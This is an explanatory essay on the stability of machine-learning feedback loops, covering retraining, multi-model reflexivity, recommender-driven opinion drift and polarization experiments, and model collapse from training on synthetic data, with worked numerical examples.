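The distribution of a population can settle even if its individual members keep moving. Kim, Ibrahim and Chung (2026), in *Intrinsic Contraction Theory and Stabilization of Probability Measures on the Wasserstein Space*, give an example with points circling in a ring. Every point drifts towards radius 1, but its speed around the ring depends on its radius. With the constants from their illustration, two points that start at the same angle, at radii 1 and 1.5, end up about 57 degrees apart and keep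 that gap. Yet if the points start spread evenly around the ring, their distribution converges to the uniform distribution on the circle of radius 1.

This could help with retraining, because a model trained on pooled data depends on the distribution, not on who supplied each record. Individual viewers could keep changing their favourite genre while each genre's share of viewing settled. But the example works only if the points start evenly spread around the ring. If they all started in one place, they would keep circling together and the distribution would never settle.

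Neither paper deals with retraining, and both work in continuous time, whereas retraining happens in rounds. Kim and colleagues apply their theory to Brockett's integrator, a standard test problem in nonlinear control. If a retraining loop contracts in every round, the property already follows from the earlier bounds on the effect of errors. The general definitions would matter for loops that do not contract in every round or that have nonlinear gains.

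### Several models, one pool of data

When several companies deploy models to the same people, each company's data depend on all of the models. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, record these effects in a "reflexivity matrix" Γ. Each entry Γᵢⱼ is an incremental gain, the most that company i's next model can move per unit change in company j's current one. They calculate it by dividing the sensitivity of company i's loss gradient to company j's model by the curvature of company i's loss. The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ is company i's own loop gain.

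If d(t) lists the distance between two runs of the system for each company, then each entry of d(t+1) is at most the corresponding entry of Γd(t). The distances therefore shrink to zero if the powers of Γ do, which happens exactly when the spectral radius of Γ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1. The spectral radius measures long-run growth per round. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when it is below 1, retraining converges to a unique set of stable models from any start. With one company, the condition reduces to ρ below 1.

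Suppose four models form a cycle in which each one affects only the next, with strength 0.7. If the first model moves by 1, the second moves by at most 0.7 in the next round, the third by 0.49, the fourth by 0.34, and the first again by 0.24. The matrix of these strengths has spectral radius 0.7, which is below 1, so the system converges. An earlier test by Narang, Faulkner and colleagues requires the square root of the sum of the squared strengths to be below 1. Here it is √(4 × 0.49) = 1.4, so the test does not certify the system. For a cycle of 100 models, every link would have to be weaker than 0.1 to pass that test.

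Weak links between models can also add up. If each of four models affects all four, including itself, with strength 0.3, the spectral radius is 1.2. Each company would measure a loop gain of 0.3 and conclude that its own loop was safe, but the system could diverge. A penalty that holds a model close to a reference adds to the curvature of its loss and so lowers the entries in its row of the matrix. If each loss starts with a curvature of 1, all four companies could restore the certificate by adding slightly more than 0.2 each, while one company acting alone would have to add more than 2.

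Even when the spectral radius is below 1, deviations can grow large before they die out. Suppose two models each have a loop gain of 0.5, and the second affects the first with strength 10, but the first does not affect the second. The spectral radius is 0.5, but a deviation of 1 in the second model can push the first model 10 units away for two rounds, and the first model's deviation may take eight rounds to fall below 1. A platform that needs to limit deviations in every round would have to calculate these intermediate values.

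Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a family of systems above the threshold, with spectral radius 1 + ε, in which no learning method does well at first. Each system has one of two possible stable points, on opposite sides of zero, and a hidden sign determines which. Noise in the data hides the sign for about 1/(2ε) rounds, and a learner that guesses wrong incurs at least a fixed excess loss each round. Total excess loss therefore grows in proportion to time over that period, even if the companies share everything they observe.

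The paper calls the result a phase transition, but its evidence is more general below the threshold than above it. Exact retraining converges below the threshold for every system that meets the assumptions, while the negative result above it covers one constructed family with noisy data. In that family, when ε = 0.01, the noise is 28 times as large as the signal and the guaranteed difficulty lasts 50 rounds, compared with only one round when ε = 0.5. The paper states that some systems above the threshold may be learnable, and that failing the test does not prove instability.

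Farina and Perdomo's approach also extends to several companies. If each company uses a no-regret algorithm, then picking a past round at random and using every company's model from that round gets closer to stable as more rounds are played. This holds for any number of companies, however strongly their models influence the data. But as with one company, the models in use may never settle.

### Crowds that choose

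The matrix test uses only the sizes of the effects, so it misses loops that settle because people move away from crowded options. Population games describe such loops. Each person chooses a strategy whose payoff depends on how many people use it, and people gradually switch to strategies with higher payoffs. The payoffs and the switching form two blocks in a feedback loop, and in 2013 Michael Fox and Jeff Shamma showed how to analyse it with passivity.

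Suppose a share x of video creators makes cooking videos and the rest make travel videos. Let q be the extra audience that a cooking video gets, with q = c(½ − x), so that crowding lowers the payoff. When q is positive, travel creators switch at a rate equal to the gain, so dx/dt = (1 − x)q. Take S = ½(1 − x)q² as the storage function. Then

dS/dt = (dx/dt)(dq/dt) − ½(1 − x)q³.

The first term in this equation is the product of the two rates of change, and the last term is a loss, so the switching rule is passive with respect to those rates, whatever the payoffs are. Crowding makes dq/dt = −c·dx/dt, so the first term becomes −c(dx/dt)², which is also negative. Storage therefore falls until q is zero and half the creators make each kind of video. The same argument works when q is negative and for every positive c, however strongly creators and audiences react.

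*Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2018) shows how to check this property for several switching rules. Arcak and Martins (2020), in *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games*, allow payoffs with their own memory and check the payoff and switching blocks separately. A recommender that divides attention between creators using last month's logs could in principle serve as the payoff block, but someone would have to prove that it has the required property.

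That may well fail. If the recommender promotes whichever topic is already popular, c is negative, and a small majority grows until one topic takes over. If creators all switch once a round by the same rule, the distance from an even split is multiplied by about 1 − c/2 each round, so it also grows when c is above 4.

*Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games* (Mabrok and Shamma, 2016) shows that the replicator dynamics, a switching rule in which strategies spread in proportion to their success, never lose stored energy. In standard rock-paper-scissors, a population following this rule circles its equilibrium forever, so it stays bounded but does not converge.

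### Does the starting point fade?

Real users behave partly at random, so their actions may never settle even when the loop is working well. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses long-run averages. It defines an AI system as having equal impact if each user's average outcome converges to a value that does not depend on how the loop started and is the same for everyone. The first condition requires the loop to be ergodic, which here means that it has one long-run distribution and approaches it from any start.

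Integral control, a common method that accumulates past errors and keeps adjusting until the total is right, can break this. Suppose a lender wants to make a total of one loan a month across two customers. It broadcasts a signal of how attractive its offer is, and each month it adds 1 to the signal and subtracts the number of loans made. Customer A borrows when the signal is above 0, and customer B when it is above 0.5.

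If the signal starts at 0.2, A borrows every month and B never does. The lender makes one loan a month, so the signal never changes. If the signal starts at 0.7, both borrow and the signal falls to −0.3, then neither borrows and the signal returns to 0.7, so each customer borrows every other month. The lender meets its target on average in both cases, so its records would show no problem, but B's access to credit depends permanently on where the signal started.

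*On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) proves that integral control can destroy ergodicity even when each user behaves benignly. Some randomness in the customers' choices would not necessarily help, because the signal could still differ from its starting value only by whole numbers. The paper also shows that a stable controller, which gradually forgets its past, always gives ergodic behaviour for certain kinds of populations and filters. Training that accumulates corrections without pulling the model back to a reference could have the same weakness as the lender's signal.

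A loop can be ergodic even if some rounds amplify differences. *On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (2017) describes loops that apply one of several rules at random in each round, and gives a condition called average contractivity. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a round multiplies differences by 1.5 or by 0.5. The worst-case gain is 1.5, so a small-gain test fails. But one round of each kind multiplies a difference by 0.75 overall, so the effect of the starting point fades and the loop approaches a single long-run distribution.

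Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to yes-or-no decisions such as credit approvals, where a small change in the signal can switch the outcome. Besides contraction, they require that every state be reachable from every other. There must also be some number of steps after which the system could be in any state, which rules out fixed cycles like the lender's.

A simulation illustrates the idea with a lender that retrains its credit scorecard every year from 2002 to 2020. Each trial has 1,000 households, with incomes drawn from US census figures for three racial groups. The groups' average default rates fall to similar levels. However, every trial begins by approving everyone for two years, so the simulation does not test whether a lender that starts by rejecting one group would reach the same result.

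## Do recommender systems run away, saturate or settle?

Published models of recommender systems predict all three outcomes. In some, a user's interest grows without limit. In others, it sticks at one end of a scale, and in others still, it settles near where it began. Much of the disagreement comes from the scale each model uses for opinions and the recommendations it allows.

### One reader and a news feed

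*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a single reader of a news site. The reader's opinion o on some issue lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes one side, p = 1 or p = −1. Each round has three steps.

1. The recommender compares the fraction of each side's articles that the reader has clicked so far. It shows the side with the higher fraction with probability 1 − ε and the other side with probability ε.
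2. The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½·o·p. A reader at 0.6 therefore clicks on 80% of the articles from the positive side and 20% of those from the negative side.
3. The headline shifts the reader's opinion, whether or not the reader clicks:

o(t+1) = α·o(0) + β·o(t) + γ·p(t).

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1, and o(0) is the reader's initial prejudice, which keeps pulling on the opinion.

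Suppose the positive side leads. The average position of the articles is then 1 − 2ε, and the expected opinion settles at

o\* = (α·o(0) + γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ).

If the negative side leads, the second term changes sign. With α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, a reader with a prejudice of 0.3 ends up on average at 0.6 if the positive side leads and at −0.3 if the negative side leads. With an even mix of articles, the same reader would end up at 0.15.

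Early clicks, which are partly luck, determine which of the two outcomes occurs, because the click fractions average over the whole history and later clicks change them less and less. Once a reader has drifted to −0.3, they click on 65% of negative articles and 35% of positive ones, so the recommender's choice looks right in the logs. But the site gets clicks on only 63.5% of the articles it shows, compared with 77% if the reader had drifted to 0.6, so the loop can lock in an outcome that is worse even by the platform's own measure.

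A strong enough prejudice determines the outcome regardless of chance. Both outcomes are possible only if the prejudice is within (γ/α)(1 − 2ε) of zero, which is 0.45 when α = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each prejudice in a range, and the results closely matched this limit.

A certificate of boundedness would have been true but uninformative here, because each new opinion is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1 and so stays in that range whatever the recommender does. A certificate of convergence to a single point would have failed because the recommender's incremental gain is infinite, although the reader's response has a modest gain of γ/(α + γ) = 0.5. The recommender's gain is infinite because it switches sides when one click fraction overtakes the other by any amount.

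A gentler rule, showing each side in proportion to its click fraction, would pass the test. The average article would then have the same position as the reader's opinion, so the recommender's gain would be 1 and the loop gain 0.5. The expected opinion would have one resting point, the reader's own prejudice. But the site would get fewer clicks. At a prejudice of 0.3, the reader would click on 54.5% of articles.

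Rossi and colleagues instead adjust ε, the amount of randomness. For a reader with no prejudice and α = γ, their formulas give these values:

| Chance of showing the less-clicked side (ε) | Long-run opinion, in either direction | Articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 62% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

The shift in opinion is proportional to 1 − 2ε, and the gain in clicks is proportional to (1 − 2ε)². Halving the shift therefore reduces the site's extra clicks by three quarters.

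### Interest without a ceiling

In the model of Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a user's interest in an item can be any number, positive or negative. In the simplest case, each time the platform shows the item, interest μ changes by kμ + b, so

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b.

This is the watch-time equation with 1 + k as the feedback coefficient. Interest converges from any starting value if and only if k is between −2 and 0, and it grows exponentially when k is above 0.

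The general results allow random, nonlinear changes in interest. Jiang and colleagues call interest strongly degenerate if its distance from the starting point tends to infinity. They prove this happens if, among other conditions, each step has a limited size and the average step points outwards by at least a fixed amount whenever interest is extreme. Weak degeneracy requires only that interest keeps reaching new extremes without limit, even if it comes back in between. Weak degeneracy follows from much milder conditions, chiefly that interest always has a chance of rising when it is above some level and of falling when it is below that level.

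Those conditions are so mild that they also cover loops most people would call stable. Suppose interest halves each round and then receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Interest then spends about 95% of its time within 2.3 units of zero, and the effect of its starting value fades. But normal noise has no maximum, so interest eventually exceeds any given level, and the loop counts as weakly degenerate. Only strong degeneracy describes a user whose interest moves away permanently.

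Even then, whether interest runs away or saturates depends on the scale used to measure it. In the paper's simulation, a user with interest μ clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), so the click probability levels off near 100% while interest keeps rising, as in the earlier log-odds example. Jiang and colleagues therefore extend their definition of degeneracy to bounded scales, where it includes approaching the edge of the scale.

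Jiang and colleagues simulate a platform that shows a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each item has its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. If the user clicks on an item, its step size is added to their interest in it, and if they see it without clicking, the step size is subtracted. They say that interest in every item diverges, but when the step size is negative, their equation pulls interest back towards zero. They compare five recommenders. One picks items at random, and two are standard learning algorithms that balance exploring new items against exploiting known ones. Another is given the user's exact current interests, and the last is given which items will reinforce themselves fastest.

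All the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed to about five items. The recommender that had data on the step sizes moved users' interests fastest, followed by the one that had data on their current interests, so better information about users made the drift worse. Adding a little noise to the rankings of the recommender with data on current interests sped up the drift, because it uncovered strongly self-reinforcing items that the recommender would otherwise have missed. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

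Adding new items helped only if the recommender showed them. In runs of 10,000 steps, the two all-knowing recommenders kept amplifying interests however fast the catalogue grew. The random recommender and the more exploratory learning algorithm stopped or nearly stopped the drift when the number of added items grew with the square root of time. The other learning algorithm needed the number to grow in proportion to time.

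This model has a simple certificate that doesn't require knowing how the user reacts to clicks. Each showing of an item moves the user's interest in it by at most 0.01, so if the platform never shows an item more than 200 times, interest in it can move by at most 2 units. The catalogue then has to grow in step with use, because the platform will exhaust any fixed set of items.

### Networks of users

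In *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) model a network of users who influence each other and all receive the same recommendation. Opinions and the recommended item's position lie between 0 and 1, and users may keep some attachment to their initial opinions. The simpler of their two recommenders shows an item at the average of the users' current opinions, the position closest to them overall. Sprenger and colleagues prove that opinions under this recommender converge to a single set of values if every user is either attached to an initial opinion or influenced, directly or through others, by someone who is.

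This model does not polarize a lone user. If the user's opinion is at 0.3, the best recommendation is also 0.3, and the opinion stays there. The reader in the earlier model drifted to an extreme partly because the site had no moderate articles to offer. With several users, the averaging recommender pulls their opinions together. If two users who don't talk to each other start at 0.1 and 0.9, and each new opinion is 40% the old one, 40% the recommendation and 20% the initial opinion, they settle at 0.37 and 0.63. A certificate of convergence would show that their opinions settle, but not that their disagreement shrinks.

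Sprenger and colleagues also calculate the range of long-run opinions that a recommender could produce, which is more informative. For a user at 0.3 with the same weights, constant recommendations of 0 lead to an opinion of 0.1, and constant recommendations of 1 lead to 0.77. These limits hold for any recommender, including one designed to manipulate opinions, but calculating them requires the influence weights of the whole network.

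Later models let opinions take any value and are used to study which objectives keep them under control. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) assume that a platform chooses its recommendations to minimize a total cost over all future time. The cost falls when recommendations agree with opinions, which represents engagement, and rises when opinions are extreme or recommendations are forceful.

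One user and one topic are enough to see how this can go wrong. Let the opinion x follow dx/dt = −2x + u, where u is the recommendation, so that without recommendations beyond the neutral position of 0 the opinion returns to 0. At each moment the platform's cost is

−e·x·u + p·x² + r·u²,

where e is the weight on engagement, p the weight on extreme opinions and r the weight on forceful recommendations. Completing the square turns this into

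r·(u − (e/2r)·x)² + (p − e²/4r)·x².

If p is above e²/(4r), every nonzero opinion has a positive cost, and the best policy brings the opinion back to 0. This inequality is the one-user case of their condition. With p = r = 1, it holds when the engagement weight e is below 2.

At e = 3, the platform benefits from keeping the user's opinion extreme. Holding the opinion at x takes a recommendation of 2x, which makes the cost −6x² + x² + 4x² = −x² at every moment. The total cost keeps falling for as long as the opinion is held away from 0, and falls faster the further away it is, so it has no lower limit. When e is between 2 and 2.5, the condition fails but the best policy still lets the opinion settle. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, like that of the small-gain theorem.

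*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, July 2026) adds a penalty for recommending content far from the user's opinion and identifies five ways the system can fail when the corresponding condition doesn't hold.

- An optimal policy exists, but one direction of opinion keeps growing under it.
- No policy is optimal. The one-user example does this at e = 2.5, where the total cost falls as the platform makes the opinion return to 0 more slowly, but jumps back up to zero if the opinion never returns.
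- The cost ignores some opinions altogether. With e = 6, p = 9 and r = 1, the cost in the one-user example is (u − 3x)². Recommending content three times as extreme as the user's opinion costs nothing, and the opinion grows exponentially.
- A constant correction for users' prior beliefs exists, but the instability survives it.
- No such correction exists, so the intended controller can't be built.

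A simulation of ten users and two topics illustrates the fourth failure. On the first topic, the users' average opinion grows exponentially while the differences between their opinions stay bounded, so a platform that monitored only disagreement would miss the growth.

Two follow-up papers build certificates for the well-behaved case. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) designs recommenders that use only the opinions of nearby users and proves stability from separate checks on small clusters. Passing these checks guarantees that the whole network is stable, but a design that fails them may also be stable.

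*Local Certificate Repair for Asynchronous Controller Updates in Recommender Systems* (Mariano and Frasca, November 2026) deals with several operators who each manage some of the users and update at different times. All their updates share the certificate's safety margin. If the margin is 1 and two operators each propose a change that uses 0.6 of it, each change passes alone but the two together may not. Under the paper's remedy, operators must reserve part of the margin before they install a change, and changes still in progress count against it. Each operator must also declare in advance the range within which its part of the system may vary.

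All of these controllers need users' opinions and the strength of people's influence on one another as inputs. The instabilities also arise in a linear model, where opinions can grow without limit. A real opinion scale is bounded, so opinions would saturate, as in the watch-time loop.

### Narrowing and popularity

The feedback loop can narrow more than users' opinions. Mariano and Frasca cite 2018 simulations by Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt as evidence that repeatedly training a recommender on logs it has influenced can reduce diversity and long-run usefulness to users. They also cite a 2020 study by Masoud Mansoury and colleagues on how the loop amplifies bias. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* analyses the loop for matrix factorization, a standard method that represents each user and item as a short list of numbers and predicts interest from how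 well the lists match. It warns that a user may end up actively seeking objectionable videos that the system first served because of a slight preference.

In a simple model of popularity feedback, two equally good clips start with 55% and 45% of the views. Each round, the platform divides exposure in proportion to the last round's views raised to a power q, and views follow exposure. With q = 1, the shares stay at 55% and 45%. With q = 2, the leader's share rises to 60%, 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8% over five rounds. With q = 0.8, the shares move back towards an even split. Each round multiplies the log-odds of the leader's share by q, so q is the loop gain.

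Rossi and colleagues find the same divide between two earlier models of product recommendation. The recommender did not distort the market when a product's chance of being recommended was proportional to its popularity, but it created hits when that chance rose nonlinearly with popularity.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that popularity bias would persist even with a perfectly accurate predictor, because ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. If so, better prediction, a natural response to the early simulations, would not remove the bias. In the two-clip example, the clips are equally good and the platform makes no error about either, so the imbalance comes from q.

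They also argue that correcting the imbalance once may not last. If the platform with q = 2 resets the shares to 51% and 49%, the leader is above 90% again six rounds later. They treat fairness as an objective to pursue over time, and argue that this can raise long-run performance by retaining creators and keeping users satisfied. Creators are also part of the loop, because they move towards topics and formats that earn engagement. A model with a fixed catalogue omits this.

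Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens in which both the films recommended to users and the films they engaged with became less diverse over time. The recommender could have caused this, but so could people working out what they like.

### What field experiments measured

Experiments can separate the two by changing the recommendations at random. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers included Chaney and Stewart, who had published the 2018 simulations. Participants used a purpose-built copy of the YouTube interface, and the researchers altered its recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics had described.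 More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before taking the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up for some participants and down for others. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among participants who saw fewer of these posts and colder among those who saw more.

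The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues looked for changes in attitudes after one sitting, while Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about the other party after people had used their own feeds for more than a week. The second experiment is closer to ordinary use and is good evidence that ranking alone can change people's feelings. The two-point shift is small, though, and is weak evidence of what a feed does over years.

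Suppose each ten days of exposure adds two points, and a fraction of the accumulated shift carries over from one ten-day period to the next. If half carries over, the shift levels off at 4 points. If 90% carries over, it levels off at 20, and if all of it carries over, it grows until it reaches the end of the scale. A ten-day experiment would measure the same two-point shift in all three cases. For the same reason, a null result after 23 minutes cannot rule out a slow accumulation too small to detect in one session.

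Both experiments also measure only how users respond to the model, which is one factor in the loop gain. Neither experiment included training a new recommender on the participants' reactions and then measuring its effect on them. The other factor, how the model changes in response to users, could be large or small.

Another kind of experiment tests how the recommender reacts to the user. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds* describes work by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues in which automated accounts stood in for people. After an account's viewing changed, the sidebar recommendations shifted to moderate content within about 30 videos, and the homepage took longer. This is mildly reassuring about how long past viewing affects recommendations. On average, the automated accounts also consumed less partisan content than the real users they were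 matched with, which suggests that people's own choices accounted for part of the partisan viewing. But the accounts had no opinions to change, so this experiment also left out half of the loop, the recommender's effect on the user. It also tested recommendations to one account rather than retraining on everyone's data.

### Quantities worth bounding

Clicks, viewing hours and survey answers all have a maximum, so proving that they stay bounded adds no information. The failures in the models above are that recommendations narrow to a few items, early chance events determine where a user ends up, or users move far from where they would otherwise have been. A certificate can address each of these directly.

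To preserve diversity, the platform could set a minimum for the effective number of items it shows, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared exposure shares. This number is 100 if a hundred items get equal exposure, and 5 if five items share all the exposure equally. Most of the recommenders in Jiang and colleagues' simulation ended up at roughly 5. A platform can check whether it meets the minimum from its own logs, without a model of its users.

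The other two require some knowledge of the user, but not always of the recommender. In the news-feed model with α = γ, the reader's response has a gain of 0.5. If the site gives each side at least a 30% chance of being shown in every round, the average position of the articles stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so the reader's expected opinion ends up within 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of where an even mix would have left it. The expected opinions of two readers with the same prejudice can therefore end up at most 0.4 apart, whichever side got the early clicks. Both bounds hold under any change to the recommender that keeps the 30% minimum, including complete retraining. The drawback is fewer clicks; in the table above, the share of articles clicked by a reader with no prejudice falls from 70% at ε = 0.05 to 54% at ε = 0.30.

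The bound on distance also depends on the baseline for comparison, a choice that isn't mathematical. An even mix of articles would bring the reader with a prejudice of 0.3 down to an opinion of 0.15. Articles shown in proportion to the reader's own clicks would leave the opinion at 0.3. A recommender that keeps this reader at 0.3 has therefore moved them by 0.15 relative to an even mix, but not at all relative to their initial view.

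## When does training on a model's own output stay stable?

Recommender systems shape their training data through people's behaviour, but generative models can do so directly, because developers may train the next model on text or images that the last one produced. Suppose a developer trains only on this output. With unlimited data, a perfect learner reproduces the distribution of its training set, so each new model is identical to the one before. Both blocks of the loop copy their input, so the loop gain is exactly 1. Every distribution is then a fixed point, whether or not it resembles human writing, and the loop does not correct any drift.

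When the training data is finite, the model changes from one round to the next. Each training set leaves out some of what the previous model could have produced, so the next model omits it too, and later rounds add further errors. Researchers call the resulting loss of diversity or accuracy "model collapse".

### Copies of copies

The effect is easy to calculate when the model is a normal distribution. In each generation, the developer draws n values from the current model, fits a new mean and variance to them by maximum likelihood, and then discards them. The values spread slightly less around their own mean than around the current model's mean, so the fitted variance is on average (1 − 1/n) times the current model's variance. With n = 100, the expected variance falls to about 37% of its original value (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 generations. With n = 1,000,000, the same drop takes about a million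 generations.

The mean also drifts, by about 1/√n of the current standard deviation each generation. These steps shrink as the spread does, and the variance of the total drift equals the original variance. The model ends up producing a single value, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent collapse. Each generation then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. As in the earlier coin-toss loop, the shrinking rounds outweigh the growing ones, so the variance tends to zero in almost every run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues prove collapse for this version in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023). With n = 100, the expected standard deviation falls to 78%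 of its starting value after 100 generations and to 8% after 1,000.

Other distributions collapse as well. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that without outside data, the distribution converges with probability 1 to a single random point. In the simplest case, each dataset is a random resample of the last, and eventually every record is a copy of the same original.

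Collapse can take a long time. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), a Gaussian model's standard deviation takes roughly n generations to vanish, where n is the number of samples drawn per generation, and the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus of the same size, and if it is absent, no later model can learn it. For a word that occurs ten times, the chance of being absent is about 1 in 22,000.

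### The first experiments

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and in a *Nature* paper (2024). They studied it in mixtures of normal distributions, language models and variational autoencoders, which generate images by learning to compress and reconstruct them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) notes that these experiments used the same number of samples in each round and drew all of them from the previous model. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarizes the main finding as the loss of the original distribution's tails, meaning its rare cases.

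In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues compared three ways of repeatedly training generative models on their own output. One used only synthetic data, one added synthetic data to a fixed set of real data, and one brought in new real data every round. Quality or diversity declined progressively unless each round included enough new real data. They named this decline Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD).

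Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduced the collapse on a small scale. When they repeatedly replaced a dataset of 200,000 celebrity photographs with generated faces, the faces became less varied until all were essentially the same. Language models trained this way on children's stories were producing non-words such as "possibilitant" by the eighth generation.

### How much real data is enough?

Hardt applies his analysis of predictors to language models, with real text as the stable signal. Suppose the developer replaces the whole training set every round, taking a share ρ from the latest model and the rest from new real text. A perfect learner's distance from the real distribution is then multiplied by ρ each round, so the loop gain equals the synthetic share. If 90% of the data is synthetic, the error falls as 0.9ᵗ over t rounds, and a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds.

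The share of real data can even shrink towards zero, as long as the shares over all rounds add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial value. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value.

These formulas assume unlimited data. With finite samples, every round adds a new error, and the real data has to keep the total under control. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, derive a bound in which the error from one round is multiplied by

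(1 − (1 − r)ⁱ) / r

after i rounds, where r is the real share. This is the sum 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …, which approaches the familiar small-gain factor 1/(1 − ρ), with ρ = 1 − r. If 10% of the data is real, the factor never exceeds 10. As r approaches zero it approaches i, so the errors simply add up. The bound also requires that changing one record in the original dataset has little effect on the output of later generations.

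Borkar proves that any constant share of new real data, however small, prevents collapse to a single point and keeps the model right on average in the long run. However, if only 10% of the data is real, the estimated frequency of a word fluctuates about 2.3 times as much as it would with a wholly real dataset of the same size, so the mixed dataset is only as informative as a wholly real one about a fifth the size.

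Bertrand and colleagues also cover models that cannot fit the real data exactly. They reuse the same real data every round and add λ synthetic examples for each real one. Their theorem guarantees convergence if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the real distribution and the best available model, and α is a lower limit on the curvature of the average log-likelihood at that model. L is not the sensitivity from earlier sections but a limit on how much the curvature changes when a record moves by one unit. Writing k for the left-hand side, the error shrinks by a factor of at most about k/(1 − k) a round, which is below 1 exactly when k is below 1/2. (The paper's conclusion prints the limit as 1, but the theorem requires 1/2.)

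If the model can match the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition allows one synthetic example for every two real ones. If Lε/α is 0.25, it allows two for every five. The condition is stricter than necessary for a perfect learner, because each round multiplies that learner's error by λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for any finite λ. The guarantee applies only if the first model is already close to the best one. With finite samples, the theorem guarantees that later models stay near the best one, though the bound on their distance from it grows very slowly with the number of rounds.

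The experiments used 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and 70,000 faces (FFHQ). Training only on synthetic images failed in every case. One diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise) remained stable on CIFAR-10 even with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. On faces, it was stable with fewer than one synthetic image for every two real ones, but image quality could deteriorate when the numbers were equal. The result on faces is close to the theoretical limit, but the constants in the stability condition were not measured, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

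### Keeping the old data

The early experiments mostly discarded old data, but developers often keep it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama language model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They presume that both human-written and machine-generated text accumulated in these datasets.

They analyse a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to outcomes that the previous one generated with fresh noise. Let c be the expected error of the first model, which is trained on real data. If each synthetic dataset replaces the last, the error after n models is cn. If the developer keeps everything, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the pool when they arrive. Their noise therefore shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds c/i² to the expected squared error. The total is

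c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 models, the error is 100c with replacement and 1.63c with accumulation. Part of this difference comes from the growing size of the dataset. If the developer discards the old data but generates a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated pool, the error after 100 models is about 5c and continues to grow like the logarithm of n.

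Accumulation works because the new errors shrink fast enough for their total effect to stay finite. It doesn't work by lowering the loop gain, since no real data enter after the first round to correct errors already in the pool.

The experiments mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by larger language models. Replacing the data raised the error on held-out stories for every model, while accumulating it kept the error level or lowered it. Accumulation also worked well for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules. For the celebrity faces, it only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues to report that the final model after accumulation performs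 worse than one trained only on real data.

Keeping old data also slows the correction of existing errors. Hardt considers a distorted first pool to which the developer adds the same amount of data every round. If 10% of each addition is real, he calculates that the error falls only as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Halving the error takes about a thousand rounds, and reducing it tenfold takes about 10 billion. The table compares this with other policies.

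| Policy | Error after t rounds | Rounds for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all data, 10% real | 0.9ᵗ | 22 |
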